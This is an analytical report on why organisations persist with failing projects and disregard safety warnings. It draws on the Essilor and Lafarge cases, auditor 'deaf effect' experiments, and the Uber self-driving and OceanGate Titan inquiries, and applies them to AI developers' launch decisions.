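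Royer's own research was a two-year study of two French companies, based on interviews and documents. Essilor, a maker of spectacle lenses, began work in 1979 on a lens that combined glass and plastic. The director of research and manufacturing questioned whether it was viable, but colleagues ignored him because he was "always sceptical". The company expected to sell about 40 million lenses a year by 1985. Tests then showed that the lens tended to break when opticians mounted it, and production costs were twice the forecast. Essilor launched the lens in 1982 and sold 20,000 by the end of the year, a tenth of its target.

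The lens went through two more versions. In 1989 a new head of research replaced the project's main champion, reviewed the evidence and recommended stopping it. Senior management rejected his advice but ordered a thorough evaluation, which estimated that the company could sell at most 1.5 million lenses a year even if it solved every quality problem. Essilor abandoned the project in September 1990, after spending more than $50 million.

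The building materials company Lafarge spent almost $30 million on a mineral additive for paper, paint and plastics. In late 1988, its senior management agreed to pay for a factory only if the project team first demonstrated that the manufacturing process worked, the product was good enough and customers would accept it. One newly hired manager raised doubts, especially after a test went badly. Others repeatedly reminded him that he had no experience with industrial products, and he eventually resigned. Management approved the factory after the team gave a presentation, even though the team had not met the conditions on quality and customers. The factory opened in 1990 and stood idle.

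Royer attributes both failures to "collective belief", a sincere conviction that begins with a champion and spreads through the organization. She does not think the champions were trying to justify their original recommendations. Two people on the Lafarge project admitted that they couldn't judge the product's potential and had taken a champion's word for it. Belief also spread because people wanted different things from success. At Essilor, some hoped to protect jobs in the glass lens factories, and some executives hoped to unite a company formed by merging a glass lens maker with a plastic lens maker.

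Her explanation and Staw's suggest different remedies. If the leader who chose the project is protecting their pride, as Staw's explanation holds, another executive from the same company could take over the decision. That is less likely to help if most of the company believes in the project, because the new executive will probably believe in it too. But as with Bennett's account of Expo 86, interviews are a weak way to tell sincere belief from self-justification.

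In both companies, the person who first recommended ending the project had recently taken over from one of its champions. Royer calls such a person an "exit champion", a manager with the credibility to question the prevailing belief, demand hard evidence and, if necessary, argue forcefully for stopping. An exit champion must also be willing to support a project if the evidence is good. Essilor's early sceptic lacked credibility on this project because colleagues expected him to object to everything, and Lafarge's new manager lacked standing. Royer also recommends mixed project teams and a well-defined review process.

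These successors come close to providing a comparison that a single case usually lacks, because they judged the same projects without their predecessors' stake in them. But they also had more bad results to consider than their predecessors had at the time of the major decisions, so the comparison is imperfect. Nor did their judgments stop the projects immediately. Essilor took another year to stop after its new research head gave his advice. At Lafarge, many team members accepted the new director's facts but rejected his conclusion, and work on the remaining uses continued for some months.

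### When the chief executive is the champion

A champion normally has to persuade someone else. At Lafarge, the managers who wanted the factory had to ask senior management for the money, and senior management set conditions, though it later waived them. When the chief executive is the champion, the same person makes the request and decides on it. Staff who think the project should end have to tell the person who controls their pay and promotion. No employee has enough standing to be an exit champion without the chief executive's permission, so the board has to take that role.

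*Dangerous Champions of IT Innovation* (Gogan, Conboy and Weiss, 2020) describes several leaders, including the chief executive of a catering company at the new Alvalade stadium in Lisbon. He announced that fans would be able to buy food and drink only with a new payment card, which the company was still developing. Construction delays then prevented a full test. At the first match, on an unusually hot day, an antenna overheated and failed, queues grew, and the tills did not list bottled water. There was no backup plan. The account mentions no internal warning that he overruled, so this may have been recklessness rather than escalation, but his public promise had made it hard for him to wait.

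In another case, the chief information officer of a large technology organization wanted to change how its staff developed software. An internal evaluation found that the existing method was clearly the best and that the proposed one suited regulated industries poorly. He chose the new method anyway, although more than 65% of the clients were in a heavily regulated field. Within a year, 14% of clients had left over compliance concerns. He then replaced the method with another, and later with a third. He continued the wider transformation each time he gave up a method, which suggests that an investigator should ask exactly what a leader is committed to.

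The third leader, the chief executive of an American medical group with more than 500 providers, listened to an internal warning. He had agreed to buy an untried AI system for checking billing codes. Under the contract, the group would pay the vendor for each claim examined and supply the data needed to train the system. A newly hired middle manager updated their résumé in case the conversation went badly, and explained the risks to him. The chief executive renegotiated the contract so that the group would pay nothing until the software consistently reached 95% accuracy, and the manager took charge of overseeing the project.

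Gogan and colleagues mostly blame gaps in knowledge. They think dangerous champions don't realize what they don't know, and focus so closely on a distant goal that they miss more immediate problems. This may be why the medical executive responded so well, since a warning can fill a gap in knowledge without threatening anyone's pride. He also gave up little, because he kept the project and got better terms. An AI chief executive whose staff want a launch cancelled faces a harder choice. The cases are too few to show how often such leaders listen, and the researchers chose them because the leaders seemed dangerous.

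### The case for persistence

Many projects that look like escalation are worth finishing. Camerer and Weber illustrate this with the film *Titanic*, using partly invented figures. Suppose a studio expects to spend $150 million and earn $200 million. Partway through, it has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million to finish. Half a film is worthless, so the studio should pay the $85 million to earn $200 million. It will lose $85 million overall, rather than the $200 million it would lose by stopping. The mistake was the original budget, but someone who saw only the final accounts might wrongly blame the decision to continue.

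Continuing can also produce information. Camerer and Weber give the example of a restaurant chain whose first renovation has become too expensive. Suppose that finishing costs $1 million and has an even chance of bringing in $1.6 million or nothing. For that restaurant alone, the expected loss is $0.2 million. But if the renovation works, the chain can repeat it at 20 others and make $0.6 million at each. The expected value of finishing, in millions, is then

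$$-0.2 + 0.5 \times 20 \times 0.6 = 5.8.$$

An AI developer could make a similar argument for releasing a product to learn how people use it. The argument is strongest for a small trial, which can provide much of the information with much less risk. The calculations above include only the company's costs. If a safety warning is right, users or other people will suffer much of the harm, and a calculation that leaves out that harm will favour going ahead too often.

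Past spending can be a reason to continue a project. Leeds and colleagues summarize three arguments from the economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon. A large initial investment may indicate that someone expected high returns. A reputation for finishing projects may encourage partners to invest alongside a company. And a company that has spent most of its money may no longer be able to afford an alternative. The last argument might well apply to an AI developer that has put most of its computing budget into one model, but it would support fixing that model as much as releasing it.

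People also make the opposite error and stop too soon. Camerer and Weber cite experiments by Chip Heath in which participants often refused to invest more if it would push the total cost over a budget, even when the investment would have paid off. Overconfidence can also help. Chen suggests that overconfident chief executives may persevere with a product that fails at first, and Kowalzick (2023) points out in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* that their bold plans might reassure investors and staff in a crisis.

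Some rejected products have succeeded. Crosby, Derzko and colleagues (1998) retell a story about Post-it notes, which senior managers at 3M reportedly turned down at first. The product's supporters sent samples to executive secretaries at large companies, who used them up and asked for more. One of the researchers had heard this as an anecdote, so it is weak evidence about what happened at 3M. Essilor provides a better documented example. Before the composite lens, it had invented Varilux, a successful lens that corrects near and distance vision without a visible dividing line. Varilux also had no initial market research, and people involved recalled that its early sales were slow too. Essilor's managers had therefore seen similar warning signs before, on a project they were right to continue.

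### Hindsight and selection

Once a project has failed, people tend to overestimate how easily they could have predicted it. They remember the warning about breaking lenses and forget the other problems that engineers solved. Royer acknowledges that it is easy to criticize bold bets after they fail. Her evidence is also limited because she studied failures. If collective belief is just as common in successful projects, it may be a normal part of innovation. Schon's work has the opposite limitation, since he studied champions whose inventions succeeded.

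Even a complete list of continued projects would not show whether leaders continue too often. Suppose 60 leaders continue after serious bad news, and 45 of them lose $1 million each while 15 earn $5 million each. The group is $30 million ahead, so continuing was a good policy even though three quarters of the projects lost money. It is also hard to say whether leaders who stopped were wise or gave up too early, because nobody knows what their projects would have earned.

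An independent estimate made before the outcome would help, and Camerer and Weber suggest looking for one in horse racing. Owners who paid a lot for a young horse may keep entering it in prestigious races, because in cheaper races anyone can buy it for a set price. The betting odds show how the public rates the horse before each race. If expensive horses in the prestigious races consistently have longer odds than cheap ones, their owners are probably holding on to them for too long. Most AI releases have no such odds, but a developer could ask both its executives and testers with no stake in the product to write down the probability of specific harms before each launch. Learning much about rare disasters would take many launches. For common failures, the company could find out fairly soon whether its leaders were more optimistic than the testers, and which group was more accurate.

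## Experiments on why managers disregard risk warnings

At Essilor and Lafarge, colleagues dismissed early doubts about projects that went on to fail. A case study can't show whether they would have taken the same doubts more seriously from someone else. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in information systems have tested this with role-play experiments. All participants read about the same troubled software project, but the researchers vary who gives the warning or how.

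In these experiments, the person who gives the warning is usually an internal auditor, an employee who checks a company's projects and reports on their risks without answering to the managers who run them. A safety tester at an AI developer does similar work, though often with less independence.

### Three forms of the deaf effect

Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, defined the deaf effect as not hearing, ignoring or overruling a warning. For *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, Sarens and Nuijten (2016) interviewed senior Dutch auditors about 11 projects, nine of them in financial services, and found examples of all three responses.

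Some managers never hear a warning because they give the auditor no chance to deliver it. One IT director cancelled meetings and stopped answering an auditor's calls. When the auditor asked a colleague to ring instead, the director picked up within seconds. Others hear the warning but dismiss it as unimportant, often by questioning the messenger's competence. One manager told the head of an audit department that auditors lacked the knowledge to judge his project.

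Managers who overrule a warning understand it but prevent it from having any effect, sometimes without openly refusing to act on it. One steering committee did not discuss an auditor's note about major concerns because it supposedly needed more recent information, so he had to collect new data and interview staff again. A risk director warmly thanked another auditor and asked him to stay in touch, but the auditor eventually concluded, "I was just talking to a wall."

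These accounts come only from the auditors. The steering committee may really have needed newer data, and its members might have described the delay as ordinary care. The auditors also chose which cases to discuss, and none chose a project that succeeded after its manager ignored the warning. The interviews therefore give a good idea of how managers block warnings, but not of how often they are right to.

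### The messenger's credibility and job

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) reports the first experiment on the deaf effect. The experiment varied the credibility of an auditor who reported bad news, describing the less credible auditor as someone who tended to "cry wolf". Participants considered the warning more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who considered it relevant were more willing to change course. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the warning seemed.

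The next experiment came closer to a release decision. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who had received a report of serious problems. They chose whether to deploy the system or hold it for more testing, while senior management pressed them to go ahead. Cuellar again varied the messenger's credibility, as well as whether reporting on the project was part of the messenger's job.

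Both factors influenced the decision by affecting how relevant participants considered the warning. Cuellar's model draws on a theory that people make complicated decisions by quickly selecting the information that seems relevant and then analysing only that information. Under this theory, a leader who thinks a warning comes from the wrong person may never weigh its content. Participants who saw a greater risk of failure were also more likely to consider the warning relevant and to change course.

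*The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* (Lee et al., 2014) found the same pattern for credibility and role, and also found that men perceived less risk than women and were more likely to disregard the warning. But the researchers in these studies assigned only the messenger's characteristics. They measured perceived relevance and risk, so some participants may have decided to go ahead first and then rated the warning as irrelevant to justify that decision. Schultze and colleagues' evidence on biased ratings has the same weakness.

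Managers can also reasonably give less weight to a messenger with a record of false alarms, because that record is evidence about whether the next alarm is real. The results for the messenger's job are more troubling, because a programmer who notices a dangerous fault may know more about it than the official reviewer, yet a manager may discount the warning because reporting faults is someone else's task.

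### Partner or opponent

In *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, Nuijten (2012) asked why managers disregard warnings even from credible auditors. He tested whether their response depends on seeing the auditor as a partner who helps the project succeed or as an opponent who exposes its failings. *Psychologische valkuilen bij grote IT-projecten* (Nuijten and Commandeur, 2016) describes his two experiments, the first with 200 participants from information management courses at Dutch universities and the second with 134 executive master's students.

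Participants read about a project that was supposed to earn €60 million. An auditor had found large gaps in its testing and warned that the result was uncertain. In the first experiment, the researchers described the same prospects to some participants as gains and to others as losses:

- **Gains:** Continuing brings a one in three chance of earning €60 million and a two in three chance of earning nothing. Stopping now earns €20 million.
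- **Losses:** Continuing brings a one in three chance of meeting the €60 million target and a two in three chance of falling €60 million short. Stopping now falls €40 million short.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied how much control participants felt they had over the project, for example by telling them that the project's experts were either nearby and easy to reach or far away. The table gives the regression coefficients. A negative number means participants were less willing to continue.

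| Factor | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor seen as a partner | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Warning described in terms of gains | −0.33 | not tested |
| Greater feeling of control | not tested | +0.36 |
| Partner combined with the other factor | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Participants in both experiments listened more to a partner than to an opponent. How much more depended on the other factor (last row). When the warning described losses, it made little difference who gave it, because participants tended to continue anyway, which fits prospect theory. Whether the auditor was a partner or an opponent mattered most to participants who felt firmly in control. Nuijten and Commandeur had expected such people to treat an opponent's warning as a challenge.

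Nuijten and Commandeur cite earlier research in which visible management controls made people feel more in control of a situation, and they note that people who feel this way tend to take more risks. An AI executive with a long safety framework and a full set of test reports could therefore feel safer than the test results justify.

*Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) found that identical facts had more influence when they came from a partner. Participants saw a partner's warning as more relevant, and it made the project seem riskier to them. Those who continued the project were not necessarily making a mistake, because a one in three chance of €60 million is worth €20 million on average, the same amount they would have earned by stopping.

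The descriptions of the auditor may also exaggerate the effect. A later experiment based on the same scenario described the opponent auditor as a "policeman" who embarrassed project owners, added no value and was "NOT TO BE TRUSTED", and the partner auditor as trusted and helpful. Because the two differed in trustworthiness as well as in their relationship with project owners, participants may have been reacting to doubts about the auditor's honesty. A safety tester whom everyone considers obstructive but honest might be taken more seriously than this opponent was.

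### Support from senior management

If managers dislike an auditor, a company could give the auditor more authority. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* tested this with 93 accounting students at a Belgian university, of whom 78 gave usable answers. Half read that the executive board gave auditors enormous support and personally checked that project owners followed the auditors' recommendations. The others read that the board ignored them. The researchers also described the auditor as either a partner or an opponent.

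The board's support had no effect on average, because it made participants more willing to listen to an opponent but less willing to listen to a partner, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The relationship with the auditor accounted for about 16% of the variation in participants' willingness to continue, and its interaction with the board's support accounted for another 4%. Each of the four groups had only about 20 people, so the apparent drop in willingness to listen to a partner could easily disappear in a larger study.

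The researchers suggest that strong support may draw attention to the penalties for disobedience, which works like describing the warning as a loss. A partner backed by the board may also no longer seem like a partner. Participants rated the supported partner as slightly less of a partner than the unsupported one (5.2 compared with 5.7), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Senior executives made more difference in the cases from the Dutch interviews than in the experiment. In at least five of Sarens and Nuijten's 11 cases, the project changed only after more senior executives had intervened or received the auditor's findings. At one insurer's subsidiary, head office stopped a project whose failure would also close the business. These executives may have had more effect because they could make the decision themselves, not only endorse the auditor.

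Intervention from above did not always damage relationships. At another insurer, where managers had long ignored warnings, executives from the audit, business and IT departments worked out a new plan together that let everyone save face. In *Partners or opponents*, Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019) followed what happened after the deaf effect in ten cases. They identified three kinds of action by auditors, two of which matched the auditor's possible roles as inspector and consultant. These actions affected whether the manager and the auditor saw each other as partners, so an auditor's reputation as an opponent may partly result from earlier warnings that a manager ignored.

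### Telling managers what their peers would do

An auditor without authority can appeal to what other managers do. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* found that participants were more likely to listen to a warning that included such an appeal, especially if they saw the auditor as a partner. In later experiments with 88 American managers and 170 students in Belgium, the auditor said that most project owners at the company changed course in these circumstances. Participants who read this were more likely to believe that their peers would stop, and those who believed it were less willing to continue the project.

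The statement's effect through this belief was small. Among the managers, the coefficients for the two steps were 0.28 and −0.24, which multiply to about −0.07. Experienced heads of audit also warned that the technique could backfire where managers compete with their peers, because some would want to succeed where others had given up.

An AI safety tester would find it hard to use this method honestly. Few companies make comparable release decisions, and they seldom explain cancelled launches. The products rivals release are public, so an accurate account of what peers do may encourage an executive to go ahead.

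### Power and self-doubt in the person receiving the warning

Most of these experiments keep the manager's position fixed and vary who delivers the warning. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison, et al., 2011) instead examines how power affects the person receiving advice. In one of its four studies, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In two others, the researchers randomly gave some participants a greater sense of power. Across the studies, powerful people took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In the last study, their final answers were also less accurate.

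This suggests that promotion could make a manager a worse listener even without a personal stake in the project, because the laboratory tasks were ordinary judgments in which participants had no prior investment. An executive with both power and a project to defend might be even less receptive, but these studies did not test that combination.

Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) found in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* that self-doubt can also make managers avoid advice. In a field study, managers who doubted their ability to do their job asked employees for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less competent as managers. These participants sought less input, were less willing to act on it, and gave a worse evaluation to an employee who spoke up. Defensiveness explained the effect, which is consistent with research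 on ego threat.

The two findings are compatible, because a powerful person can still feel inadequate for the job. A powerful, confident executive may think advice is unnecessary, while an insecure one may find it threatening. Staff would see both executives disregard advice, but the remedies differ, because evidence of past misjudgments might make the first more open to advice and the second even more defensive.

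### Why staff soften or withhold bad news

Some warnings never reach managers because people are reluctant to report bad news. Researchers call this reluctance the mum effect, and *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) argues that it can make runaway software projects worse. A well-known example is Confirm, a travel reservation system that a subsidiary of American Airlines' parent company was building with two hotel chains and a car rental firm. The partners cancelled it in 1992 after spending $125 million, more than twice the original budget. The subsidiary's chairman admitted that managers had apparently concealed serious technical problems.

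*Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) discusses how even auditors, whose job is to report trouble, sometimes keep quiet. Auditors have told researchers that they feared for their careers if they criticised an executive's favourite project. One had lost a job after speaking up and, with a house and a family to support, would not risk it again. Legal protection may help against dismissal, but a company can also punish an employee by leaving them out of meetings or giving the next interesting project to someone else.

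The mum effect and the deaf effect can reinforce each other. In Fast and colleagues' field study, employees spoke up less because their managers seldom asked for their views. A manager who receives few warnings may take the silence as agreement. Staff can also soften a warning instead of withholding it. The role-play experiments omit this softening because they give participants a clear warning.

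A file without written objections is therefore weak evidence that staff had no concerns. Investigators could learn more by comparing early drafts with the final report, or by asking testers what they told one another. If the wording became milder at each level, the executive may have made a reasonable decision based on poor information. But an executive who had punished people for earlier warnings would share responsibility for the poor information.

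### How well the experiments fit AI safety warnings

The choice in Cuellar's study, between launching a system and holding it for more tests, is close to the one an AI executive faces. The auditor in Nuijten's experiments, who found gaps in testing, resembles a safety tester who complains of having had too little time. Executives can check such a complaint against test plans and dates.

Many AI safety warnings are harder to check because they predict harms that may never happen. This can unfairly damage a tester's credibility. Suppose that before each of ten launches, a tester warns of a 5% chance of serious harm, and that this estimate is exactly right every time. If the launches are independent, the chance that none of them causes serious harm is

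$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A tester who accurately warns of a 5% risk of disaster before each of ten launches will, more often than not, see no disasters. An executive who remembers only the outcomes may conclude that the tester cries wolf. That description led participants in the 2006 experiment to discount the auditor. Recording the probabilities the tester stated would make the tester's reputation somewhat fairer, but ten launches are too few to distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

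Safety staff are also likely to look like opponents of a launch, since their warnings often mean delay. The experiments suggest that they would do better to build a reputation for helping product teams before any dispute arises. They could do this if companies involved testers early, when changes are easier to make. But a tester who depends on a product team's goodwill may hesitate to recommend cancelling its launch, so closer cooperation could also lead to milder warnings. None of these experiments measured that effect, because the auditor gave the same warning in every version.

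The biggest difference is who would be harmed. In the experiments that specified the stakes, the company stood to earn or lose money. An auditor could restate a warning as a gain by pointing out that stopping would secure €20 million. A tester who fears that a chatbot will encourage users to harm themselves has no equivalent gain to offer the company. The tester could mention lawsuits and lost customers, but this would invite the executive to weigh the injuries against expected revenue. It is also unclear whether prospect theory's predictions about losses apply when the losses fall on strangers. Some executives may be more cautious with other people's safety than with company money, while others may worry much more about the cost of a delay than about a harm they will not suffer.

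These experiments also can't show whether a personal stake makes leaders ignore safety warnings, because none of them varied whether participants had chosen the project. In the experiment on top-management support, participants were even told that they had inherited it, which makes them more like the inheritors in Staw's study than the choosers. Yet many of them disregarded an auditor they disliked. So if an AI executive disregards a warning from an unpopular safety team, that alone doesn't establish escalation, because a successor with the same opinion of the team might disregard it too. In the Dutch interviews, the managers of two projects had incentives tied to finishing on time. Auditors encountered the deaf effect on both, but also on projects where they mentioned no such incentive.

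## Official inquiries into Uber's self-driving car and OceanGate's submersible

An official accident inquiry usually gives the fullest record of a single case. Investigators can question many witnesses, compare their accounts with physical evidence and compel a company to hand over documents. They also know the outcome, so they can check a warning against what went wrong. The Dutch auditors' interviews had none of these advantages, because they gave only one side of each dispute.

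Two such inquiries concern technology companies whose staff had warned of danger before people died. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In June 2023, Titan, a submersible built by OceanGate, imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

### Uber's test programme

Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015. By early 2018 the unit had more than 1,000 employees, with 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe. Operators sat behind the wheel and were supposed to take over if the software failed. Until autumn 2017 a second operator sat beside them and noted problems on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that a new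 tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person to do both.

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees about the pressure on the unit then. Dara Khosrowshahi had become Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017, and the unit's leaders feared he would close it. They planned to impress him with a demonstration ride around April 2018. Directors earned about $1 million a year, and leaders did not want to be remembered for presiding over the project's end. Some staff received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had recently ended them.

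In November 2017, an Uber product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply by itself. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could surprise other drivers and the operator should handle real emergencies. An employee pointed out that it might also make the ride smoother. The change made the car depend more on its operator's attention, just after Uber had removed the second operator.

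### Robbie Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and its vice president of software, Jon Thomason. The Information later published the email. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and that some operators did not seem properly vetted or trained. One car had driven along a sidewalk for several metres. He complained that senior managers left records of such incidents unreviewed for days or weeks.

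According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also wanted a second person back in each car.

The recipients reportedly did not reply, although Gizmodo relays an account that Miller's superior told him the team would review the issue. Five days after the email, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. When Miller's email became public, Uber did not address his specific claims but said the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road" and would resume testing only after making safety improvements. According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed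 up'*, Khosrowshahi was blunter at a staff meeting, where he used those words several times.

Miller was about to leave for another job when he wrote, and he later worked for Anthony Levandowski, a former head of the unit whom Uber had fired. He may therefore have had reasons to think badly of the unit, but The Information corroborated his claims with 20 current and former employees. His claim that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, which would mean about 14 cases that month, is harder to reconcile with the official record. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over a year and a half. Miller may also have counted damage that operators caused while driving the cars themselves.

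### What the NTSB found

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then held off braking for one second so that the operator could act. After that it still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if braking could prevent a crash, not if it could only reduce the severity.

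The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to address the complacency of people monitoring a machine that seldom fails. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

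Much of this supports Miller. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Its policy was to dismiss them, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the others. The NTSB also concluded that a second operator could have spotted the hazard and reminded the driver of her duties. If Uber had cut its Tempe fleet by 85%, it would have had six cars there instead of 40.

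The unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety. It made its head of operations responsible for operational safety, though he had no experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that a technical team worked on system safety, but Miller had no separate operational safety department, so he had to send his warning to the people running the programme he was criticising.

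None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions Miller's email or explains why executives did not act on it. The agency determines causes without assigning fault, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits. Uber was a party to the investigation. These rules encourage companies to cooperate, but they give investigators little reason to examine an executive's motives. The term "safety culture" describes a whole organization, so it leaves open whether one leader's personal stake mattered.

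Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and commissioned internal and external reviews. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. New cameras sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and a new safety department worked independently of the developers. Any employee could now ask Uber to suspend testing.

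Uber also turned the Volvo cars' factory-fitted emergency brakes back on. It had disabled them during self-driving tests, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere. Engineers solved the interference after the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radars, so a fix may well have been possible earlier. In Volvo's simulations, the brakes prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

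### Whether Uber's leaders escalated

The Uber case meets some of the four conditions for being classed as escalation. The jobs and reputations of Meyhofer and his senior team depended on the project, and Miller was in a position to know about its problems. But the crash came only five days after his email, and executives who meant to investigate could have taken that long too. Business Insider's anonymous sources describe earlier warnings. Some say that Meyhofer reacted with frustration to people he considered naysayers, while others describe him as well-intentioned but in over his head.

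It is also unclear whether someone without a stake in the project would have acted differently. Miller, who had previously worked at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, wrote that Waymo might have grounded its entire fleet for weeks after an incident like the one on the sidewalk, though this was only his opinion. Some recipients of his email were lawyers, who presumably had less to lose from a delay than Meyhofer, but they reportedly did not reply either. Khosrowshahi inherited the project and kept it going after the crash. Around two years later, according to Efrati, another manager sent him a 1,500-word email warning that the unit had made no meaningful progress. By then Uber had spent about $2.5 billion on it.

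Schedule pressure and weak channels for warnings therefore explain the crash at least as well as any leader's personal stake. A new head of the unit with the same deadline and no safety department might also have left the cars on the road.

### OceanGate and David Lochridge

At OceanGate, one person had far more control. Rush, the company's founder and chief executive, championed the Titan and had no superior to persuade. Michigan Public (2025) describes him as the submersible's designer and pilot. The company sold places on its Titanic expeditions for $250,000. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, testified that OceanGate had phased out its work with a University of Washington laboratory in 2016 and that Rush had decided to do all the engineering in-house. Good Morning America reported that Lochridge answered "Arrogance" when asked why.

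David Lochridge's inspection report for OceanGate, dated 18 January 2018, later became an exhibit in the Coast Guard's investigation. In it, he asked for the pressure test results for the viewport, the submersible's window, and noted that the engineering director had refused to produce them. The next day, the company held a meeting about his concerns. According to a court claim quoted in Heavy's *David Lochridge*, Lochridge objected at the meeting to OceanGate's refusal to test the hull with methods that find flaws without damaging the material. According to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, Rush replied that he understood the risk and was going into it "with eyes open". OceanGate fired Lochridge immediately after the meeting.

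Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which passed his concerns about the Titan to the Coast Guard in February 2018. OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 towards its legal costs. It also sued him for breach of contract, fraud and misappropriation of trade secrets. In the lawsuit, the company called his report of retaliation false, according to ABC News. Eight months after he complained, OSHA had not begun to investigate and had 11 cases ahead of his, according to the testimony in Manila Bulletin. The two sides settled in November 2018, and Lochridge withdrew his complaint.

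He told the Coast Guard's hearing in 2024 that an OSHA investigation might have prevented the deaths. OceanGate declined to comment on his testimony, CNN reported. The implosion confirmed only part of his warning. The glue runs and other imperfections he saw did not cause the deaths, because they were in an earlier hull that OceanGate had since replaced, although he testified that it reused "everything" else, according to Newser's *Whistleblower*. His complaints about missing test records and the refusal to test the hull were about how the company worked, and the Coast Guard later found serious faults in its practices.

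### What the Coast Guard found

The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation published its 335-page report in August 2025, after a two-week public hearing the previous year. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) describes how the board singled out Rush, whom people had repeatedly warned, as a major reason for the disaster. The board considered the deaths preventable. It identified OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance as the main cause, according to The Maritime Executive (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that the Titan had repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for only 650.

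No one independent of OceanGate had reviewed the Titan, although such reviews are standard practice. Earlier dives had revealed structural anomalies in the hull, which the company did not investigate, according to PortNews. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* adds that OceanGate was under growing financial pressure in 2023 and had stored the Titan outdoors over the Canadian winter, when changes in temperature damaged the hull. Rush took four people down in the submersible in June 2023.

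The board also found that OceanGate had fired staff to discourage others from raising safety concerns, so Lochridge's dismissal may have deepened the mum effect among the staff who remained. The Independent's *Titan sub disaster report latest* (2025) quotes the board's description of "glaring disparities" between the company's written safety protocols and its actual practices.

The board concluded that Rush's negligence contributed to the four other deaths, and it would have referred the case to the Department of Justice if he had survived. A company spokesperson said OceanGate had wound down its operations and was cooperating with the investigation. Rush could not respond to the findings, so the inquiry has much less evidence about his reasoning than about his actions.

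### Whether Rush escalated

OceanGate is a much closer example of escalation of commitment than Uber. Rush had designed the vessel, sold tickets for it and piloted it. The warning came from a senior employee whom Rush had called "the best man for the job", according to court papers that Fortune (2023) describes. Rush stayed committed for another five years, through a lawsuit against the employee and signs of damage to the hull.

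No successor or colleague faced the same decision without Rush's stake in it, but his choice can be compared with industry practice and OceanGate's own rules. Submersible operators normally accept an independent review, which Rush did without. OceanGate also failed to meet its own written protocols, which give some idea of what the company considered prudent when no particular dive was at stake.

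However, Rush may simply have misjudged the danger from the start. He took the engineering in-house before Lochridge wrote his report, and he told Lochridge that the dives would be among the safest things he ever did. That confidence alone could have led him to dismiss a warning, even if he had no pride to protect. His presence on the last dive is strong evidence that he believed what he said, and it counts against Lochridge's view that the company was only about making money. But years of defending a choice can also produce sincere belief. Escalation is the most likely explanation for at least some of Rush's persistence, though the inquiry can't separate it from overconfidence and a shortage of money.

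### Lessons for AI developers

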